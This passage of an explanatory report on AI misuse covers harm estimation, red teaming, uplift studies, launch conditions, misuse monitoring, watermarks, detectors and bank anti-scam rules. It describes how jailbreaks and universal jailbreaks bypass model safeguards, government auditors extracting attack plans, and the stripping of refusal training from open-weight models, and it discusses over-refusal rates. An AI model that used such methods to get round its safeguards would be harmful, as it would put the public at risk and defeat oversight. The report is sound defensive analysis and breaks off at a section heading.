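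These totals are very uncertain. Suppose each of the four figures for scams with the agent could be three times too high or three times too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the true harm would be 81 times larger or smaller than the estimate (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), which gives a range from about $1,200 to $8.1 million. Errors usually cancel to some extent. If the four are independent, the combined error grows with the square root of the number of factors:

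*3^√4 = 3² = 9 times either way, or roughly $11,000 to $900,000*

The two figures are probably not independent. If the agent turned out to be unusually good for scams, more scammers would sign up and each would use it more, so both figures would be too low. The realistic range is somewhere between these two ranges.

An estimate this vague can still be useful, because it helps the firm decide what to find out. The number of scammers and the loss per victim are the same in both columns, so a mistake in either makes the difference larger or smaller but can't make it disappear. A mistake about the success rate can. If social media platforms caught more of the automated replies, and the rate fell from 5 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, scams with the agent would cost:

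*20 × 5,000 × 0.0002 × $2,000 = $40,000*

The result is the same without it, so the firm would learn more by testing how often automated replies get through than by refining its guess about the number of criminals.

The formula also helps to compare precautions. If the firm capped each account at 1,000 replies a year to strangers, scams through the agent would cost $20,000, less than scams would cost if there were no agent. But the scammers would go back to their old tools, so the cap can reduce the marginal risk to about zero but not below it.

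NIST recommends using both numbers and qualitative judgement, and the sockpuppet row shows why. A smear campaign that drives someone out of a town is hard to price, and the $5,000 may be much too low. An average can also hide a small chance of something far worse. The largest error is usually that the calculation assigns zero to any misuse nobody listed.

### Red teaming

Red teamers deliberately try to misuse the system. According to NIST, they should have relevant expertise, independence from the developer and no incentive to fail. They should know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would, and the company should waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If real abusers would have more time or money, the company can compensate by giving the red teamers extra access or an easier task.

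For the firm, this could mean paying two outsiders for a week. Their goal might be to get 20 fake reviews onto a private copy of a review site, starting with only a free trial. A bonus for each success would make them try harder. "See if you can break it" is a much worse instruction, because nobody can tell afterwards whether the testers succeeded.

Red teaming can give strong evidence of a problem but only weak evidence of safety. If 1 per cent of attempts to make the agent post a scam message succeeded, testers who tried 300 times would still see no successes about one time in 20 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The 20 scammers in the estimate make 100,000 attempts a year, so 1,000 of their messages would get through. Real abusers also repeat whatever works and share it. Rescorla adds that a model may respond differently to the same request each time, so a tester who tries each trick only once may miss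 one that works occasionally.

Large developers' products have the same weakness. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that US government auditors bypassed the safeguards of all four of the most used chatbots.

Tests before release also miss combinations of tools. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs and 120 sets of three, before counting the order in which it uses them. Abusers also bring their own tools. A scammer might use the firm's agent for the first public reply, a different chatbot for the private conversation and a cloned voice for the phone call. A test of the agent alone would find only a polite reply to an unhappy bank customer. NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product, which catches some of these problems. The firm can also have its testers act out a scam from beginning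 to end, using any other software they like. Neither method covers every combination, so the firm also has to monitor for misuse after release.

### Uplift studies

Red teaming establishes whether misuse is possible, while an uplift study measures how much the system helps abusers. The firm could recruit 40 people, give 20 of them the agent, and ask everyone to produce 50 believable reviews for the private site in an hour. The other 20 should have a general chatbot and ordinary scheduling software, since real abusers already have those. Without these tools, the study would mostly measure the value of chatbots in general.

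Suppose 16 people finish with the agent and 8 without it. The estimated uplift is 40 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anything from about 12 to 68. The firm could conclude that its agent probably helps, but the result would be of little use in deciding whether the "200 reviews each" in the estimate should be 100 or 400.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts the standards of older fields such as medicine and economics to these trials. It starts from a framework with four tests of a study's validity: whether the difference between groups is more than chance, whether the system caused it, whether the task measures what the researchers care about, and whether the result would hold for other people and places. It then adds a principle on transparency and repeatability.

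The firm's study would be good at showing cause, because it assigns people at random. It would be much weaker on the last two questions, because paid volunteers may not write like business owners with a grudge, and a private review site doesn't have a real site's filters.

Even well-funded studies are hard to interpret. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that models keep changing, that the ordinary tools used by the comparison group keep improving, and that participants differ in how well they use AI. A study that takes six months may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 practitioners, report partial solutions, such as shared libraries of standard tasks and fixed versions of the test software, which would at least make studies comparable.

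These studies make most sense for severe harms, where a developer can't wait for real cases. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to expensive ones only if the first results indicate a risk or are inconclusive. For fake reviews, the firm would probably learn more from a month of use by 200 real customers than from an experiment with 40 volunteers.

### When to delay or withdraw

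The firm should write down what would stop the launch before it sees any test results. Afterwards, with a launch date announced and salaries to pay, almost any result can look acceptable. Its conditions might be:

- The agent will not post automatically until a customer has proved that they control the business named on the account.
- If the red team gets more than two fake reviews published in a week, the launch waits until a new test succeeds in blocking them.
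- If the firm confirms more than ten scam accounts in any month, it switches off replies to strangers for everyone.

The exact numbers matter less than having them. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch should decide whether the product has met them.

NIST suggests leaving a safety margin between the risk estimated before release and the risk expected in real use, because abusers keep learning after release. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. If the risk is too high, the organisation can delay, add safeguards or release to fewer people. Starting with 200 verified businesses would cost the firm some early revenue but give it evidence from real use while mistakes were still small.

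The largest developers publish their conditions in documents called frontier safety frameworks. These include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ and change often, but the basic method is similar. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it becomes a serious concern. It then tests its models for that capability and sets particular safeguards for each level.

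These frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, so they give the firm almost no help with fake reviews. They also differ on whether to include political manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework and left it to other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later.

Commercial pressure is a more serious objection. Developers write these frameworks, judge their own compliance and can revise them. OpenAI's April 2025 version said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to acknowledge this publicly. One can argue that holding back alone may achieve little once the danger exists anyway, but the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others. NIST's draft does not solve this, because it lets each organisation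 choose how much risk to tolerate. A published framework at least lets outsiders see when a company has changed its conditions, and European law now requires some developers to assess these risks in any case.

### Finding uses nobody listed

After the launch, the firm can replace some of its guesses with observations. NIST recommends monitoring in tiers, with cheap software scanning everything and people checking what it flags. If the firm confirms 60 scam accounts in the first year instead of the expected 20, and the other figures still hold, the difference due to the agent triples from $60,000 to $180,000. The new figure is probably still too low, since the firm counted only the accounts it caught. NIST also suggests keeping a record of how past predictions compared with what happened, from which a team could see whether it tends to guess too high or too low.

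A filter for scams and fake reviews will find only scams and fake reviews. To discover other kinds of misuse, a company has to look at what people actually do with its product, ideally without employees reading private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described a way to do this in *Clio*, an account of a system that Anthropic built for Claude. It works in four stages:

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details.
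2. Software converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that are too small.
4. The system arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

The system can find misuse without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. For example, it found a network of automated accounts that used similar requests to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, because asking for a short article about a product is normal. Analysts saw the pattern only when they looked at the conversations together.

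The reply firm could do something similar on a small scale by having a model summarise and group a sample of its agent's posts every week. The firm might discover that 30 accounts registered as florists mostly send sympathetic replies to people who have lost their pets, then ask for a fee to return the animal. Probably nobody at the firm would have listed that misuse in advance, but the firm could then add it to the threat model, estimate the harm and test for it.

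The rule that removes small groups protects individual users, but it also hides a lone abuser whose requests resemble nobody else's. Grouping is therefore best at finding abuse common to many accounts, and much worse at finding the rare user who is planning something terrible. To find that user, a company still needs filters for specific dangers and ways for outsiders to report what they see. NIST recommends rewarding people who find weaknesses and promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

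### Does publishing a list of misuses help abusers?

Publishing information about risks can encourage or help people to exploit them. Discussion of misusing GPT-2 seems to have followed the publicity about its dangers. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes a hacker who appeared to search companies' published bug reports for ways to attack them. The same hacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies being extorted.

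The risk depends almost entirely on the level of detail. A dishonest café owner learns nothing from reading that reply software can produce fake reviews, but the exact wording that gets past the firm's filter would be useful to thousands of people until the firm fixed the filter. The firm can therefore publish the categories of misuse and share working methods only with the model's developer and the platforms concerned. For biological weapons, even the outline of a threat profile may be sensitive, and NIST accepts that developers might share some details only with national security authorities.

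If companies keep everything they learn about misuse secret, each has to discover the same abuse for itself. NIST encourages developers to share verified incidents with databases and each other in a standard format. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists sharing incident information among the areas that still need work.

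### Dividing the work

The same notice calls for clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. A reasonable division follows from what each can see and control:

| Task | Developer of the model | Deployer | What a ten-person firm can manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | The model's abilities, judged partly from similar earlier models | The tools, accounts and customers it adds | One page, updated with each new feature |
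| List abusers and trace their steps | Severe misuse in any product | Misuse of this product | An afternoon with two outsiders |
| Estimate harm | Harm across all products | Harm to customers and the people they contact | A spreadsheet with low and high figures |
| Test | Capability tests, red teaming, uplift studies | Red teaming of the finished product | A week of testing by outsiders |
| Delay or withdraw | Whether to release the model, and to whom | Whether to launch each feature | Written conditions and an off switch |
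| Monitor | Patterns across many deployers | Accounts, posts and complaints | Posting limits, weekly samples, an address for reports |

A small firm can't test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and shouldn't have to. NIST advises deployers to start from the developer's own risk information, and asks developers to explain what companies building on their models should do. But the firm still has to look for misuse that the developer can't detect. The developer may see millions of requests for friendly replies without knowing that 30 of the accounts posting them belong to one person. The firm can see which accounts a customer has connected, how they paid and what members of the public complain about. This information is often more useful than the text for detecting fake reviews and sockpuppets.

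## How much misuse do technical safeguards prevent?

The reply firm's posting limits and weekly samples are fairly weak safeguards. The developer of the underlying model can do more. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter prompts and outputs, leave dangerous material out of the training data, and ban abusive accounts. Testers have measured how hard it is to get past some of these defences. It is much harder to measure how much misuse the defences prevent, because a would-be abuser who gives up leaves little trace, and the first developer can no longer see one who switches to another model.

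### What each layer has to go on

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can judge a request only from the conversation. If someone asks how a phishing email works, the model can't check whether that person trains bank staff or plans to steal from a bank. The training also leaves gaps. Rescorla explains that nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, even one very similar to its training examples, so users can reword a request until the model complies. Security researchers call a technique that gets past the safeguards a jailbreak, and one that works on many different harmful requests a universal jailbreak.

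Filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that check a request before the model answers or an answer before the user receives it. A filter on answers can catch a dangerous reply even when the user has disguised the request. But some filters cover only one subject. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that extra monitoring for one category of misuse can leave the others much less protected.

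Removing dangerous material from the training data limits what the model learns, whereas refusal training and filters limit what it outputs. But the developer has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, and some material, such as a chapter on software flaws, may help both attackers and defenders. The model may also infer some of what was removed from related material, and a user can often supply the rest by pasting in a document or letting the model search the web.

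Many harmful requests look innocent on their own, so account monitoring covers many conversations. Suppose a user asks for a polite email telling a customer about new bank details, then a German translation, then a reminder for customers who haven't replied. Accounts departments send messages like these every day, but if the same user requests them in the names of 40 unrelated companies, the likely explanation is invoice fraud. A filter that checked each message separately would miss this pattern, while an investigator who looked at the whole account would quickly become suspicious. By then, the user may already have sent some of the emails. A banned user can also open another account, steal someone else's login, or buy access from an unauthorised reseller.

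### Refusing too much

A developer could prevent nearly all misuse of its model by making it refuse everything, so a test of safeguards also has to measure how often a model answers harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines this rate with how often the model refuses harmful requests on the same subjects, giving more weight to the refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, so a model with an excellent score could still be very useful to a propagandist.

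Even a small rate of mistaken refusals affects many people. If users send a chatbot a billion harmless requests a day and its filters block one in a thousand, it turns away a million of them. Rescorla points out that people who are wrongly refused tend to try again with more persuasive wording. Honest users then start to behave like attackers, which presumably makes real attackers harder to spot.

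Developers can block fewer legitimate requests by checking who is asking. Anthropic offers the public its model Claude Fable 5 and gives trusted organisations Claude Mythos, a version of the same model without the safeguards, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A security company can then test its own defences without having its requests blocked. This helps large organisations more than students or freelance researchers, who may have equally good reasons to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

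### Why three layers are weaker than they look

Developers combine layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a model has three layers, each of which misses one harmful attempt in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is:

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand*

This is a hundred times better than a single layer, but an abuser can keep trying. The chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is:

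*1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63, or 63 per cent*

Banning accounts helps by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer closes an account after 20 attempts, its owner has about a 2 per cent chance of success. Someone with 29 accounts, the number the Bangladeshi fake-news operator rotated through, could make 580 attempts and would have a 44 per cent chance.

Real layers fail together more often than this calculation assumes. Developers may build a model and its filters from similar training data, so a disguise that fools one can fool the others. If one attempt in 20 uses a disguise that fools all three layers, at least 50 attempts in every thousand would get through instead of one, even if each layer still misses only one in ten overall. A developer that tested each layer separately would not detect the difference.

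The attempts aren't independent either. An abuser who repeats the same failed approach may never succeed, while one who learns from each refusal may succeed much sooner than the formula predicts. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, nearly every later attempt works, and other people can copy the method. The time or money it takes to find a reusable jailbreak is therefore more informative than the failure rate of a typical attempt.

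### How long do safeguards hold?

The UK's AI Security Institute measures that time. Its experts pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the developer's rules. By December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, but some systems had become much harder to break:

| What the experts compared | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
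| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| Other misuse and biological misuse, on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the experts got past the older model's safeguards with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new attack for the newer one. The improvement came from extra layers of protection and faster repairs, not from greater intelligence. Across models, the AI Security Institute found that general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute thinks the developer's effort matters most.

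These times are for experts, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. A jailbreak also doesn't guarantee that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. However, in February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, attackers may soon be able to use cheap computing instead of hours of scarce expert work.

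The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with malicious hacking requests. Its researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every request, The Decoder reports. That is much longer than the ten minutes in the table for misuse outside biology, so protection against hacking may have improved considerably. But the tests involved different models and probably different requests. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

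*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical or cyber attacks. The researchers built software that combines the components of known jailbreaks into new ones, then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. Their estimates assume that the attacker has the same software.

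Finding a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI warns that this does not certify either model as secure, because the test covered a limited set of attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

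In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It asked two of them about attacks meant to cause mass casualties and the other two about attacks on the electricity grid. The safeguards on all four reacted, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the auditors got round them with common techniques and obtained a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the information sufficient to carry out an attack.

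These results seem to conflict with FAR.AI's finding that Claude and one of OpenAI's models resisted its attacks. Timing may explain part of the difference, since FAR.AI published its results in July and may have tested newer models. The tests also set different standards. FAR.AI looked for a single method that would get past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests, whereas GAO needed only one plan from each chatbot. A real attacker would also need only one plan, so a model can do very well on FAR.AI's test and still give dangerous help to someone patient.

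GAO's tests are strong evidence that safeguards do not reliably stop a determined person, but they don't measure marginal risk. Someone with a search engine and several weeks might have assembled similar plans. The speed is still worrying, because an attacker who needs less than a day has less time to lose interest or attract attention.

A developer can repair a hosted model after someone finds a weakness. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after a jailbreak had exposed the model's hacking abilities, the US government barred non-citizens from using it. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were citizens, addressed the jailbreak, and restored access on 1 July. Legitimate users lost the model for nearly three weeks, but the suspension removed the dangerous version from public use.

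### What open weights change

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, and most of the other layers of protection are lost too. People who download the model can leave out the developer's filters, and the developer has no accounts to ban. Rescorla describes undoing the refusal training as relatively straightforward, with little loss of ability, and notes that uncensored versions of popular models are already widely available. Better attack methods discovered later will also work on every copy already downloaded.

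Removing dangerous material before training is the main safeguard that can survive a download. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot then tested how well several models could exploit real software flaws:

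| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so the rest of the new training added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. This is probably because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on understanding code, and Moonshot wanted a model that excelled at code.

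Moonshot did achieve its narrower aim, at least on this test. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open-weight model, but the released version is slightly worse. A hacker who can already download DeepSeek's model therefore gains little from Moonshot's, so its marginal risk is small. But one company can achieve little alone, because anyone who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can use DeepSeek's model instead. Each company can also use the other's model as the baseline for judging its own, and a series of small increases in risk can then add up to a large one.

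Filtering training data may work better for specialised knowledge that a model can't easily pick up from general material. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on open-weight protein models, which are biological tools, not chatbots. It found that filtering was effective and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but that the effect might not last after fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. Someone could use the missing data to teach the model what its developer had left out, but they would need to obtain that data and know how to use it, which is much harder than downloading an uncensored chatbot.

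An abuser who switches from the best closed model to an open-weight one also loses some capability. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap on a different index. This delay gives defenders some time, but the closed models of half a year ago were already useful to criminals. According to The Decoder, the institute warned that the growing hacking ability of open-weight models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

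### How a watermark works

Other safeguards help people recognise AI-generated material after it has left the model. One is the watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that software can detect but readers normally can't. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a well-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

Each time the model is about to choose a word, software marks a random share of the vocabulary and makes the marked words slightly more likely. (Strictly, models choose pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) A secret key and the preceding text determine which words the software marks, so the selection keeps changing. A sentence usually has several suitable next words, and the text still reads naturally. Later, anyone with the key can recreate the selections and count how many of the words in a text had been marked.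 They then calculate a score:

*z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))*

Here *T* is the number of words in the text, *g* is how many of them had been marked, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the software marks each time. Someone writing without the watermark would use about γ*T* marked words by chance, so the top of the fraction is the surplus of marked words. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the count varies by chance. Dividing one by the other shows how surprising the surplus is.

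Suppose a text has 200 words, 140 of them marked, and γ is 0.5. Chance alone would produce about 100 marked words, so the surplus is 40:

*z = (140 − 0.5 × 200)/√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40/7.07 ≈ 5.7*

About one in 100 million texts without the watermark would reach such a score, so a teacher or a platform could be almost certain that the watermarked model had written at least part of this text.

Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 14 of 20 words were marked, the share would still be 70 per cent, but *z* would be only 1.8. Ordinary writing would contain that many marked words about one time in 17, so the test is of little use for a typical social media comment. Editing also weakens the pattern. If someone replaced half of the 200 words, about 120 words in the new version would be marked, and *z* would fall to 2.8. The real score would probably be lower still, because replacing a word can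 change whether the words after it count as marked. The software also has little opportunity to choose marked words when only one continuation is right, as in a quotation or a telephone number.

A more basic limit is that the text has to contain a watermark. Someone who runs an open-weight model can usually switch off the software that adds it, or ask a second model to rewrite the text. Watermarks are therefore better at identifying careless users than determined ones. They also don't show whether a text is harmful, since a letter to the council may have one because a chatbot corrected the spelling, and disinformation written by hand has none.

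### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing where the file came from and how it was changed. A group of technology and media companies developed C2PA, the most widely supported standard. A camera or editing program that supports it calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, adds details such as the time and the device, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes even a few pixels afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. AI image generators can attach the same kind of record, which is one way to comply with laws that require labels on AI content.

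Dishonest users can easily remove a file's provenance record. Taking a screenshot usually strips it, and so does uploading the picture to some websites. A missing record is weak evidence of anything, since most genuine photographs don't have one either. A valid signature only establishes who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. Someone could still use a real camera to film an actor playing a whistleblower.

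Provenance records are more promising as a way to support genuine material, because honest people have an incentive to keep them and forgers have an incentive to delete them. Rescorla argues that better ways of showing where legitimate content came from might reduce the risk from AI disinformation, even though much fake content can't be reliably detected. For example, a news photographer's signed pictures of Kamala Harris's rally in Detroit could have helped to answer the claim that AI had generated the crowd.

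This approach works much better for photographs and recordings than for text, because people constantly copy words from one place to another without copying the record. For example, a reader who pastes two sentences from a newspaper's signed online article into a chat does not send the signature with them.

### Why AI-text detectors accuse so many innocent people

If a text has no watermark or provenance record, detection software has to rely on the writing itself. It may look for unusually predictable words or for patterns learned from examples of human and AI writing. Vendors often advertise high accuracy, but even a highly accurate detector can produce many false accusations when AI-written texts are rare.

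Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 5 per cent are AI-written. Its detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest:

| | Essays | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 500 | 475 |
| Human-written | 9,500 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 570 |

The share of flags that are wrong is:

*95/570 = 0.167, or one in six*

The detector is as accurate as its seller promised, but it still produces many false accusations because most of the students are innocent. Human-written essays outnumber AI-written ones by 19 to one, so even a 1 per cent error rate produces 95 false flags alongside the 475 correct ones. About half of the flags would be wrong if only 1 per cent of the essays were AI-written, compared with about one in 100 if half were. The same software can therefore be fairly trustworthy on a website full of generated articles and dangerously misleading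 in a class where almost everyone wrote their own essay. Developers face this problem with their own filters too, since only a tiny share of requests to a popular chatbot are harmful.

An error rate of 1 per cent may also be optimistic for some writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61 per cent of essays that people had written for an English-language exam. Detectors and the models whose writing they try to recognise have both had three years to improve since then.

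A flag that text is machine-written can reasonably prompt a closer look, such as asking a student to discuss their essay, but it shouldn't be enough for a punishment. Knowing that a machine wrote a message isn't especially useful against influence operations and fraud, because millions of honest people use the same machines.

### Do blocked abusers give up or go elsewhere?

Safeguards can prevent misuse even if they can be bypassed. Many people who want to do something harmful are impulsive or lazy, and hours of refusals may put them off. If they continue, each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the account. Even someone who gets past the refusals may leave plans and drafts on the developer's computers. Investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic used such records to discover many of the influence operations they later reported publicly.

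The AI Security Institute makes a different argument for imperfect safeguards, which is that they can give society time to adapt. The cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall quickly, so a dangerous ability will eventually become cheap and hard to control. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay that point. During the delay, which some researchers call an adaptation buffer, governments can prepare and defenders can use the same ability themselves. For example, software companies could use the best models to find and repair security flaws before criminals have anything as good. The delay only helps if defenders use it, so hospitals, for instance, would still have to install the repairs.

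Rescorla is more pessimistic and thinks preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. He argues that safeguards, at best, force well-funded attackers to use open-weight models, which means supplying their own computers and accepting slightly older capabilities. He concludes that policy should focus on the downstream harm from misuse. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi fits this argument, since it apparently went ahead even though ChatGPT refused to help plan it. FAR.AI's results suggest that an abuser may not even need an open-weight model, because the safeguards on another company's chatbot could be far easier to break.

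The disagreement is largely about what happens to people after a refusal. A developer can count the people its safeguards stop, but the number it needs is smaller:

*misuse prevented = people stopped × share who do not succeed elsewhere*

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a well-defended model and its safeguards stop 900 of them. If two thirds of those 900 then succeed with another model, the safeguards have prevented only 300 cases of misuse, although the developer could truthfully report that it had stopped 90 per cent of abusers. Nobody has published a good estimate of the share who succeed elsewhere, so nobody can say what percentage of misuse safeguards prevent.

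The share of misuse that safeguards prevent probably varies a great deal with the crime. A scammer who needs friendly messages in good English can switch to an old open-weight model and lose almost nothing, so safeguards may do more to expose scammers like this than to stop them. For someone trying to build a biological weapon, the difference between the best model and last year's could matter much more, and most developers already concentrate their strongest safeguards on this risk. A delay of several months may also matter more when very few people are trying and each faces other obstacles.

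The share of misuse that safeguards prevent also depends on what other companies do. If Grok's safeguards were as hard to bypass as Fable 5's, people whom Claude refused would have fewer alternatives, and Anthropic's existing safeguards would prevent more misuse. FAR.AI found that every weakness in its tests was of a known type with a known defence, and that other leading developers already use those defences. The less protected companies could therefore close much of the gap without new research, but they can't do anything about the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

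## What can platforms, banks and public bodies do that developers cannot?

Banks, platforms and public bodies can interrupt misuse whichever model produced the text, even an open-weight model that nobody can recall, because people who misuse models still need things that no model provides. A scammer needs a bank to move the victim's money, a propagandist needs a platform to show posts to real people, and someone who floods an office with objections needs officials to accept them.

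Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They describe harm as a chain. A developer builds a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Developers' safeguards act on the first two links. Adaptation acts on the other three, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against it or remedying the damage:

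| Step | Scam | False election story | Flood of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Close accounts that receive stolen money | Remove networks of fake accounts, ask for proof of personhood | Charge fees, check identities |
| Defend | Delay suspicious payments | Warn voters, publish official answers early, attach notes to posts | Limit length, sort and group submissions |
| Remedy | Refund the victim | Correct people who believed it, rerun the election in extreme cases | Reopen cases that staff decided badly |

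Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation largely because models are getting cheaper to build, which makes access harder to control. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, by one estimate. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. But they offer the framework as a way to generate ideas and don't claim that any particular measure works. The best evidence that a measure does work comes from banking.

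### Making banks pay for scams

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into sending money to another UK account. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The rule also encourages banks to prevent scams, especially receiving banks, which previously had much less reason to stop scammers from opening accounts with them.

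Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, compares the rule's first year with 2023. The value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower, a fall of £73 million a year, and the share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. Together, these changes considerably reduced what victims lost for good, as a share of the original losses:

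*before: 1 × 0.46 = 46 per cent*

*after: 0.79 × 0.35 = 28 per cent*

Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which was less than the fall in fraud losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher refund rate of 88 per cent because it leaves out claims that the rule doesn't cover.

The rule applied to every bank at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics instead compares firms with one another. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 per cent at most. This pattern is consistent with the new costs being responsible, but firms with unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway. In interviews, banks said the rule had prompted or speeded up many of their new controls,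 which supports the first explanation.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputes the apparent success and reports that this kind of fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 figure includes many scams from before the rule. Frontier Economics counts a scam when the victim paid, so its evaluation misses recent victims who haven't yet realised they were deceived. Romance-scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they find out. The evidence is therefore weakest for long, conversational frauds, where language models are probably most useful to fraudsters.

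Some scammers also seem to have moved to payments outside the rule. Losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the extra losses would cancel just over half of the £73 million. Another worry was that people would become careless once they expected a refund. Banks have rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of care, but that share could rise as more people learn about the rule, which only 24 per cent of consumers had heard of in January 2025.

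Banks can also delay a payment, which gives them time to talk to a customer who is still under a scammer's influence. British banks used to have to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* gives them up to 72 more hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore's major banks can hold a payment for a day or block it if they suspect a scam and more than half the money in an account of at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours (Malay Mail, 2025). A scammer could stay under that limit by taking 40 per cent a day, but each extra day gives the victim another chance to have doubts.

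The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam cases fell by 14.4 per cent and losses by 17.9 per cent in the first half of 2026. Singapore had also ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation and begun blocking more scam websites, so nobody can tell how much the payment holds contributed.

### Finding accounts that act together

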